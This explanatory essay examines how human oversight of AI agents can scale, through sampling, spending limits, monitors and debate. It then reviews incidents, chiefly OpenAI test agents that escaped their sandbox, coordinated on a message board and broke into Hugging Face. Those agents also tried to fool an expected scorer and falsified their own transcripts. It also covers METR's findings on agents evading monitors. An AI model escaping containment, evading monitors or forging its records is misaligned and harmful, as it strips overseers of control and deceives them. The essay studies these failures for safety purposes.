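The fakes also cover only frauds that their writers have thought of. A clerk who catches every altered account number in the tests might still approve a real fraud, such as an invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist. The company could base new fakes on frauds at other firms and on its own near misses, and retire each one when clerks begin to recognise it.

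## How far checking scales

Premise 5 is that checking can keep pace with the work. If the invoice company grew tenfold, its clerk would face 1,000 consequential steps a day. Some AI developers already run agents on a far larger scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take over eight million hours, a month's full-time work for about 52,000 people.

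Anthropic doesn't attempt independent human oversight of every consequential step. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that software screens every action before it runs. People read very little of the record, so Premise 5 depends on how much they can establish about work they mostly never see.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happens to human review as output grows comes from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

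The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. If reading time grows in proportion to length, each reviewer needed about three and a half times as long to read their share.

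The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that a person reviewed with written comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Given the growth in volume, these figures imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

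None of this produced a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden decline, but note that their measures miss many defects and outages. Much of the human review may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have replaced it adequately. But developers undo a change only when someone notices a problem, so a hidden security flaw would not appear in these figures.

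The conditions at this company were unusually favourable, with no limit on how much AI its developers could use. Anthropic has the same difficulty with review, however. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it describes human code review as its bottleneck and refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up only part of a job. If review takes a share r of the original time and agents do everything else s times as fast, then:

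overall speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

If human review takes 20 per cent of the time on a job and agents do the rest ten times as fast, the whole job gets done about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than five times as fast. A company therefore gains more from cutting review as its agents get faster.

A single review can also take longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that one of the company's models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. A reviewer following such a task in full might have to understand two days of skilled work. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that agents on a standard coding test tend to write longer code changes than the reference solutions, even when their changes work.

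### What a banking agent's oversight costs

McKinsey's figure of 70 to 75 per cent for human oversight, cited in The Business Times, is a share of an agent's variable running costs only. The figure's source, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), attributes another 20 to 25 per cent of these costs to tokens, the units of text for which AI providers charge. Variable costs exclude computing infrastructure and the specialists who maintain the agent, so oversight's share of the full running cost is lower.

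Another example in the guide suggests how much lower oversight's share of the total cost could be. An agent that helps 2,500 new customers a year open accounts costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers raises the cost to between $15,000 and $20,000. The extra 2,500 customers cost about $5,000, or $2 each. If oversight accounts for 70 to 75 per cent of that $2, it makes up about 23 to 38 per cent of the original total. This estimate is rough because the two examples may describe different agents.

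McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of an agent's runs in this kind of work. At $1.40 to $1.50 of oversight per customer, each reviewed run would cost $7 to $15, enough for several minutes of an expert's time. McKinsey also estimates that agents can cut the full cost of opening an account from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even with two to four human teams overseeing them. These are a consultancy's unaudited estimates, but they suggest that a bank can afford a good deal of oversight.

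At $40 an hour, the invoice company's clerk costs $200 a day for five hours of review, or $1 per invoice. Reading all 10,000 steps would cost nearly $17 per invoice. If the company grew, the clerk's method would still cost $1 per invoice, so the company could keep up if it was willing to hire more clerks. At a billion steps a month, even finding enough reviewers would be a problem. There are four main ways to get more oversight from each hour of human attention.

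### Random samples

The first is to check a random sample. If the clerk checks 5 per cent of the consequential steps, a single harmful step escapes the sample 95 per cent of the time. But the chance that the sample contains at least one of 20 harmful steps is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The company takes 2,000 consequential steps a month, of which 20 are fraudulent. A 5 per cent sample is 100 steps, or one day's work for the clerk, and has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of the frauds. On average it includes only one, and the company pays the other 19. Sampling is therefore useful for learning that fraud is happening, but it is unlikely to stop any particular fraudulent payment.

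A random sample with no harmful steps also puts an upper limit on how common harmful steps are likely to be. If a share p of all steps is harmful, the probability that n randomly chosen steps are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 steps, this probability is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. If all 300 are harmless, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of its steps are harmful. For a harmless sample of any large size, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of steps sampled.

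Showing that at most one per cent of steps are harmful takes the same 300 clean samples whether a company has a million steps or a billion, so this kind of checking scales well. But that limit allows more harmful steps as the total grows. One per cent is 20 frauds a month among the invoice company's consequential steps, as many as it already has, and ten million harmful decisions in a billion. Showing that at most one decision in a million is harmful would take three million clean samples, or 25,000 hours of reading at 30 seconds each.

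These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful step in the sample. If the clerk misses 30 per cent of the frauds sampled, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls from 64 to 51 per cent. The upper limit on the fraud rate after 300 apparently clean samples also rises, to about 1.4 per cent. If the clerk caught only 14 per cent, the rate for testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, that limit would be about 7 per cent.

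The company can improve its chances of catching a bad step by sampling riskier steps more heavily. It might check every change of bank details but only 5 per cent of payments to accounts unchanged for a year. It should still check a few steps from every category, because a fraudster who learns that a category is exempt will use it.

### Inspection games

Random checks can also prevent harm if whoever might cause it knows about them and has something to lose. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and some of the early work concerned arms control. Suppose an outside contractor who operates some of the invoice agents could gain g from a false payment, but would lose L in fines and future business if the company caught it. If the company checks each payment with probability q, cheating doesn't pay when:

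q > g / (g + L)

If the contractor stands to gain $8,000 by cheating and lose $72,000 if caught, checking just over 10 per cent of payments makes cheating a loss on average. The contractor must not be able to predict which payments will be checked. If the clerk checks only on Fridays, the contractor can cheat on Mondays at no risk.

Checks might similarly deter an AI agent if it expects detection to lead to correction or shutdown and acts to avoid that. An agent that misreads a delivery note isn't weighing the odds of detection, so checks do not deter it.

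Deterrence also fails when a single irreversible act is valuable enough. If the contractor could gain $10 million and still lose only $72,000, the company would have to check more than 99 per cent of payments. If the contractor could disappear with the money and lose nothing, even checking every payment afterwards would not deter the theft, and the company would have to stop the payment before it went out. Later checks also cannot deter an agent whose choices don't depend on what happens after it acts, so its act would have to be stopped beforehand too.

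### Totals and limits

A second method is to check the total effect of many steps instead of each step. At the end of each day, the clerk can compare the amount the company authorised with the amount that left its bank account. A duplicate or unauthorised payment makes the two amounts differ. The comparison takes about as long for 1,000 payments as for 100, and the bank's figure does not come from the agents.

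A total can be correct even when a payment went to the wrong account. If an agent sends $24,000 to account 9082 instead of 4417, the same amount leaves the bank. The clerk can find the error by comparing the company's records with each supplier's monthly statement, which will show that the invoice is unpaid. That takes more time, and it doesn't help if the supplier is fictitious.

Limits work before the money leaves. If software caps what the agents can spend in a day, then:

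greatest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices and stops the payments

For example, the company could cap all payments to recently changed accounts at $20,000 a day. If suppliers complain within 20 working days, the company can lose at most $400,000 this way before it learns of the problem. It can halve that maximum by halving the cap or by confirming payments with suppliers twice as quickly. The maximum doesn't depend on how well the clerk judges individual steps, but it holds only if the software applies the cap to every way money can leave.

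Totals and limits work for harm that someone can count, such as money spent, records deleted or messages sent. Leaks of confidential information have no comparable total. An agent that sends one supplier's prices to a competitor does the damage with a single message, and no records are missing afterwards.

Programmers can check a finished program by running tests instead of reading each line. Wang and colleagues warn that when AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. The programmer then has to read the tests instead of the code, to check whether they capture what the program should do. A person can avoid this problem by writing the tests before the agent starts, and can reuse them on many versions of the code.

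### Approving a plan once

The third way to save attention is to approve a set of steps at once. The clerk could approve a standing list of suppliers, with each one's account number and monthly payment limit. The payment software would release any payment that fits the list and send the rest to the clerk. If the company grew to 1,000 consequential steps a day and 900 of them fit the list, the clerk would again have 100 to check.

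This depends on a precise plan and on software outside the agent to enforce it. "Pay account 4417 up to $30,000 in October" leaves little room for interpretation, while "settle the overdue invoices" would cover a payment to almost anyone. Approving a plan saves the most time when the work repeats. If the agents draw up a new list of 100 payments every morning, the clerk still needs five hours to check each list properly.

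A plan can also go out of date. Pan, who wrote the letter in The Business Times, asked a senior banker whether the bank could adjust an agent's authority on the spot when circumstances changed. The banker found the question difficult and said it needed more analysis. Pan points out that agents act faster than people can change the policies that govern them. Possible safeguards include having a standing list expire every month and letting the software suspend a supplier as soon as someone reports a fraud.

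A budget limits how much can be lost, but it doesn't show whether the money was spent correctly. If a clerk approves $30,000 for a supplier and an AI agent pays $24,000 for boxes that never arrived, the payment still fits the approved plan. Approving a plan works well against an agent that departs from its task, but it does little about one that carries out the task badly.

### Automated readers and the few cases people see

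The fourth method is to have software read everything and pass the most suspicious cases to people. Anthropic's internal system does this in two ways. A monitor checks each action before it runs, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reads records afterwards. According to Mint, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

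Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that the second system flags one or two cases in every 1,000. If these are the same flags, the system screens 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see about one in every one or two million, or 50 a week. Reviewers could spend hours on each, but the value of their review depends almost entirely on whether the software chooses the right 50.

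Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, sells a monitor that divides the work more finely. According to *Announcing Watcher Live*, fixed rules first approve or deny 55 per cent of actions in Apollo's own traffic. A cheap, fast model reads the rest and passes anything doubtful, about 6 per cent of all actions, to a more expensive model, which makes the final decision. At those rates, the cheap model would read 4,500 of the invoice company's 10,000 daily steps and the expensive one about 600. This costs much less than having the expensive model read everything, but the expensive model never sees a harmful step that the cheap one classifies as harmless.

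Automated readers can also help detect harm that builds up across many sessions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes an early method in which a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. A person can read the top level and check the details when a pattern looks suspicious. At the invoice company, this might reveal dozens of small edits to one supplier's contract. But if the first summary leaves out an edit, the summaries above it will miss it too.

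### What the published figures leave out

Anthropic reports three measures for this kind of oversight, according to Infobae: coverage (the share of activity the software reads), latency (how long detection takes) and escalation rate (how much it passes on). None of these shows what share of harmful actions the monitor misses. A monitor may block only one decision in 47,000 because the agents behave very well or because it misses most of the harm.

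The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in Anthropic's test. At that rate, a billion decisions a month would produce about four million wrongful blocks, almost 200 times the total number of blocks Anthropic's internal monitor made. The two systems may check different kinds of work, but the internal monitor probably has a much higher threshold for blocking. Anthropic would have to test the monitor with harmful actions to learn how much harm it misses as a result.

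GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains how to evaluate systems that check records of AI agents' actions afterwards. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, found published information on such systems only from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript its employees flagged independently. GovAI argues that this means little if the employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

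GovAI recommends that developers plant artificial attack transcripts and report what share reaches human reviewers, and what share of those the reviewers recognise and escalate. Multiplying the two gives the share of attacks that the whole system catches. If the software sends reviewers 80 per cent of the planted attacks and they recognise and escalate 70 per cent of those, the system catches 56 per cent, and better reviewers could raise that to at most 80 per cent.

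GovAI also wants developers to report how much of their models' output they monitor in each type of deployment, and how long it takes to detect an attack. Monitoring can miss an entire type of deployment for months. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not check any traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges there. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so reviewers would not have received it later.

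Delay matters because a flag that arrives after the harm cannot prevent it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search of old records that flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, for closer review. The search found a January incident only in August. Automated readers make a search on this scale possible, but a seven-month delay is long enough for money to disappear and logs to expire.

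### A reader and a sample together

The invoice company could combine an automated reader with random sampling. At ten times its original size, it has 1,000 consequential steps a day, of which ten are fraudulent, and the clerk still has time to check only 100. A random 100 would include one fraud on average. If the reader ranks all 1,000 by suspicion and the clerk checks the top 100, those might include nine of the ten frauds. With a miss rate of 30 per cent, the clerk would then stop about six frauds a day instead of fewer than one.

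The gain disappears if the reader makes the same mistakes as the agent. Even with good software, one fraud a day remains among the 900 steps that no person reads. The company could have the clerk check 20 of these at random each day, which would take an hour. Over a month, there would be about a 36 per cent chance that the sample included at least one missed fraud. That is too low to rely on for catching individual frauds, but the checks would reveal a serious failure quickly. If the reader started missing half of all frauds, the sample would include more than two of them a month.

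The clerk adds much less if the reader has a hard limit on what it can recognise. In Anthropic's test, people stopped very few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, even though they saw every one. If the system had shown them only the flagged steps, they could not have stopped any of those commands.

### How debate narrows a dispute

AI systems could also help people judge work that is too long or difficult to read. In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which answer is right. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the person can concentrate on the point in dispute.

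A debate between two AI systems can reduce how much a person has to read. For example, one system claims that all 2,000 of a company's consequential steps last month were correct, and the other disagrees. The first divides the steps into two groups of 1,000 and defends both. The second chooses the group that it says contains an error, and the first divides that group again. After 11 rounds they are arguing about a single payment, which a clerk compares with the contract and the bank's record. For a billion steps, 30 rounds would be enough.

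No person checks the other 1,999 steps. The clerk trusts them because the second system found nothing wrong, so that system must be able to find errors and must report the ones it finds. If both systems misread a delivery note in the same way, they will agree and the clerk will never hear of the error.

Another difficulty in early theoretical work on debate was that the honest system might need an impossibly large amount of computation to defend a true answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) for tasks that a person could in principle complete by following a long procedure and making a judgement at certain steps. They proved that an honest system can win the debate with only slightly more work than carrying out the procedure, even against a dishonest opponent with vastly more computing power. In the basic version,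 the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the procedure is. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

They also covered procedures in which human judgements vary at random. The number of judgements needed then depends on how much small changes in those judgements affect the final answer. If a tiny change could reverse the answer, the person would have to judge many more steps.

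The proof relies on several conditions that may not hold in practice. Someone must be able to break the task into steps that a person can judge, and the honest system must be able to carry them all out. Checking that 2,000 payments match 2,000 contracts fits this description, but deciding whether a new supplier will still be in business in five years does not, because no list of small checks settles it. The person must also judge the disputed step accurately enough for the procedure to tolerate any errors. Finally, training must produce an honest debater, and the proof doesn't show how to do that.

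An honest system may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. A dishonest opponent can exploit this by making an argument so complicated that the flaw is too hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a protocol in which the honest side needs about as much computing power as its opponent. The protocol also requires a stability condition, which roughly means that the answer must not depend on tiny differences in how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

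Experiments with people have had encouraging results in a narrow setting. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they could not read, while two models that could read them argued for different answers. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the models' help. The models could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence that didn't depend on trusting either model. Questions about a story have a known answer in a text of limited length, so the result does not show that debate would work as well for an agent's decisions.

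### How oversight fares as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens when a weaker model oversees a stronger one. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it, and scored both with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the guard's rating minus the opponent's is D, the guard's chance of winning is:

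1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With equal ratings, the guard wins half the time. A guard 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time.

The researchers had models of different abilities play four games: a debate, a search for a hidden flaw in code, the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify secret enemies, and a simulated conflict. They compared each model's rating at a game with its general ability. In their framework, skill at a game stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. If skill at deceiving rises faster than skill at guarding against deception, oversight gets harder even when both sides gain the same amount of general ability.

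They used these results to study a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. More links make each gap smaller, but every link has to work. If three links each work 80 per cent of the time, all three work only 51 per cent of the time. When the final model was 400 points of general ability above the first, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for finding the flaw in code and 9.4 per cent for the simulated conflict. The chances were lower for larger gaps.

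These percentages come from fitted curves and games with simple rules, so they are not forecasts for a real company. A real overseer can also use bank records, spending limits and the power to stop the agent, which the games leave out. But the results for debate differed greatly from those for the other games, so a method that works for checking arguments may not work as well for finding a flaw that someone has deliberately hidden in code.

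### Which harms each method can bound

| Harm | Suitable method | What the method can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors, such as misread delivery notes | Random sampling | The highest likely rate of error |
| Loss of money or other things people can count | Limits and reconciliation | The largest loss before someone notices |
| Departures from a routine job | A precise plan that software enforces | That completed steps stayed within the plan |
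| Harm with a recognisable pattern | Automated readers with planted tests | The share missed, for attacks like the tests |
| An error in a long calculation or argument | Debate | That a capable opponent found no error it could prove |
| One irreversible act | A gate before every such step | That someone examined the step before it happened |

Premise 5 is therefore true of the harms in the first two rows, where a company can grow a hundredfold without hiring a hundred times as many reviewers. A low average rate of harm is not enough when a single step could leak confidential data or make an enormous payment, so a person has to examine each such step beforehand. The number of these steps determines how many reviewers a company needs, so the company has to limit such steps as it grows. The invoice company could do this by making more of its payments recoverable, for example by holding payments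 to new accounts for three days, and by keeping confidential prices away from agents that can send email.

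## What records revealed after real incidents

Real incidents test premise 3, on complete and trustworthy outside records. They show what companies had on file when something went wrong, who noticed and how long it took them, and what nobody could establish afterwards.

### Ninety-seven emails

One of the clearest cases predates AI agents. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function the firm had stopped using years before. No second technician checked the installation. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending millions of unintended orders.

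An internal system had already recorded the fault. Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, it sent staff 97 automated emails that named the error. Knight had not set the emails up as alerts, staff did not usually read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them. Anyone who understood the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the server or switch it off. Once the losses began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

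Knight had a prompt and accurate record but no oversight. The invoice company would be in the same position if its payment software sent a warning about every mismatched account to a mailbox that nobody was assigned to read. Someone has to be responsible for reading the warnings and have the authority to stop payments.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models exploit flaws in software. Each agent has to use one specified flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got into its target. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many of them used a shared store of software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then took control of parts of Hugging Face's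 production systems and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package store | An internal team sees agents using a message board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity on the internal network | Responders trace it to the test and the message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
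| 4–5 July | The package store fails under heavy use by agents | Responders find that agents had gained administrator control, and rebuild the store; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about activity inside OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
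| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely source |

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI (2026) made its agents' role public on 21 July.

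OpenAI was partly lucky to discover its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion when it did. The alert of 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own systems that was not part of the intrusion. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. The link was convincing because the two companies' separate records matched. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, OpenAI might have learned of its part only from Hugging Face.

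Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the package store as a message board. Yet OpenAI acknowledges that a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication. Unlike at Knight, where nobody read the record, people at OpenAI read it and let the test continue, which is a failure of premise 4 rather than premise 3. A test of hacking skill produces suspicious activity by design, so the responders may have set a high threshold for stopping one.

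OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the intrusion, but it made this estimate about its own system and after it knew what to look for. A page would have helped only if responders had then stopped the test. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule might have helped more in June than another alert.

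Before the incident, OpenAI monitored reasoning mainly in internal coding, not in research tests like this one. Its earlier figure of less than 0.1 per cent of traffic unmonitored applied to internal coding agents, so much of the traffic elsewhere could have been unmonitored.

Discovery took longer in Australia, where OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after discovering it. By comparison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face nine days after the break-in there began, and Hugging Face had noticed it without help.

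If a notice arrives after a delay of 84 days, an organisation that keeps its access logs for 60 days will already have deleted the relevant entries. It then has to rely on the AI company's account of what the agents did.

### How METR reconstructed the incident

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

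About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The first records METR received were less complete. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested that selection by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

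This time METR traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set, 93 of them to the exact action. It concludes that these agents wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages, although a sample of 100 can't exclude a figure slightly below 95 per cent. The transcripts hold only a little over 90 per cent of the board's activity because many have gaps.

The larger set also changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If METR had reviewed only OpenAI's first selection, its report would not have included this.

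Three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check properly. One agent overlooked a large part of the data for an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

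An agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label. The analysis agent that wrote up the incident made a subtler error by not making clear that the submission was deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, where it made up about 5 per cent of the agents. So although METR had evidence from sources other than its readers, it had little assurance that the readers' errors were independent of the agents' errors. METR noticed no specific case of an analysis agent lying, but was not confident that it would have detected one.

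### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee had concluded from the company's analysis that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. Fortune described the agents as looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's report also attributes the attack to a search for solutions.

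METR also had the agents' written reasoning, and it reached a somewhat different conclusion about their motives as stated there. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. The agents had found a shortcut to the flags, but they inferred from a published paper about the test that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that used the shortcut. OpenAI had not installed such a scorer, but much of the agents' joint work went into trying to fool it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of a search for information about how it worked.

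METR's analysis agents labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and could give each agent more than one. They labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping other agents. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. METR did not check these labels closely and considers those two motives hard to separate.

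The distinction still affects what a company can do. If agents are only trying to get the answers, the company can hide them better. But agents trying to get past a scorer may try to defeat any check they expect, including one that exists only in a paper they have read.

In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none in which it tried to, so an overseer who relied on the agents to report one another would have received no reports.

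### Transcripts with false entries

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so some tried to change what the transcripts recorded. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, misstate a command or its result. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. It found no successful attempt to edit an existing entry, but could not exclude subtler falsification, because a good enough forgery might leave no trace in the transcript.

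This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's technical report, according to which none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts could both be true if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. But METR thought that if OpenAI had used a scoring model, it would have read transcripts like these. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither report resolves the discrepancy.

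A tamper-evident log would not have exposed these entries because they were already false when the software recorded them. The agents had broken into the system that carried out their tool calls, so the recorder was relying on a source they could tamper with. The invoice company would face the same problem if its agents could alter the supplier database's reply before the gateway received it. Comparing the log with the database would reveal the difference.

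The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning and often described their attempts at falsification in it. In this case it was again useful as a warning, because it helped expose faults in the record of their actions.

The copy of the message board may not match the original messages, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had obtained administrator access to the system that stored them. METR considers it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but it had no transcripts from that later activity to check.

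### What the investigation left out

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. Either way, the investigation excluded the May message boards, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's account of how the June and July alerts were handled.

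Some gaps remained within the period too. OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so METR could not run it. The transcripts recorded no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. Around 01:30 on 12 July many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was, and the attack may have wound down largely by accident.

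OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's text. It also limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version contained more than 100. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the removals did not hide anything important to its conclusions.

### Forty-four incidents at four companies

METR had looked for similar problems before July, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust.

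METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating. That condition matters because hundreds of OpenAI's July agents worked together for days while the company was not looking for that kind of activity. OpenAI had launched these agents itself, so they do not exactly fit the definition of a rogue deployment.

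The Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The incidents included breaking out of test environments, inventing results and covering up evidence. METR rated incidents for overreach (how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits) and for deceptiveness, which covers lying to users and erasing evidence.

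METR collected these 44 incidents from public documents, companies' private reports and its own tests. The list contains only what someone noticed and passed on, so it cannot show how often such incidents occur. It probably undercounts the most successful deceptions, because an agent that erased all the evidence would not appear in it.

METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality and agents could potentially disable or fool them. A METR researcher playing the role of an AI model inside Anthropic got past the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR therefore expected current models to find evasion very hard, because they had to reason in writing to solve difficult problems. That argument is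 weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor.

The companies could not veto the report, but METR let them withdraw silently before they approved the release of their information. A company with alarming records could have left without the public learning that it had taken part. METR also let companies redact details, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant.

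### What an investigation would need

On 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, the proposal would have companies log incidents systematically and commission deeper investigations of the most serious ones. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them in depth.

Investigators would establish which models were involved, under what conditions, with which safeguards switched on, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also examine whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for causes, such as training runs that had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address them.

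The proposal asks for much more than METR received in August.

| METR's proposal | METR's August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments that recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
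| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

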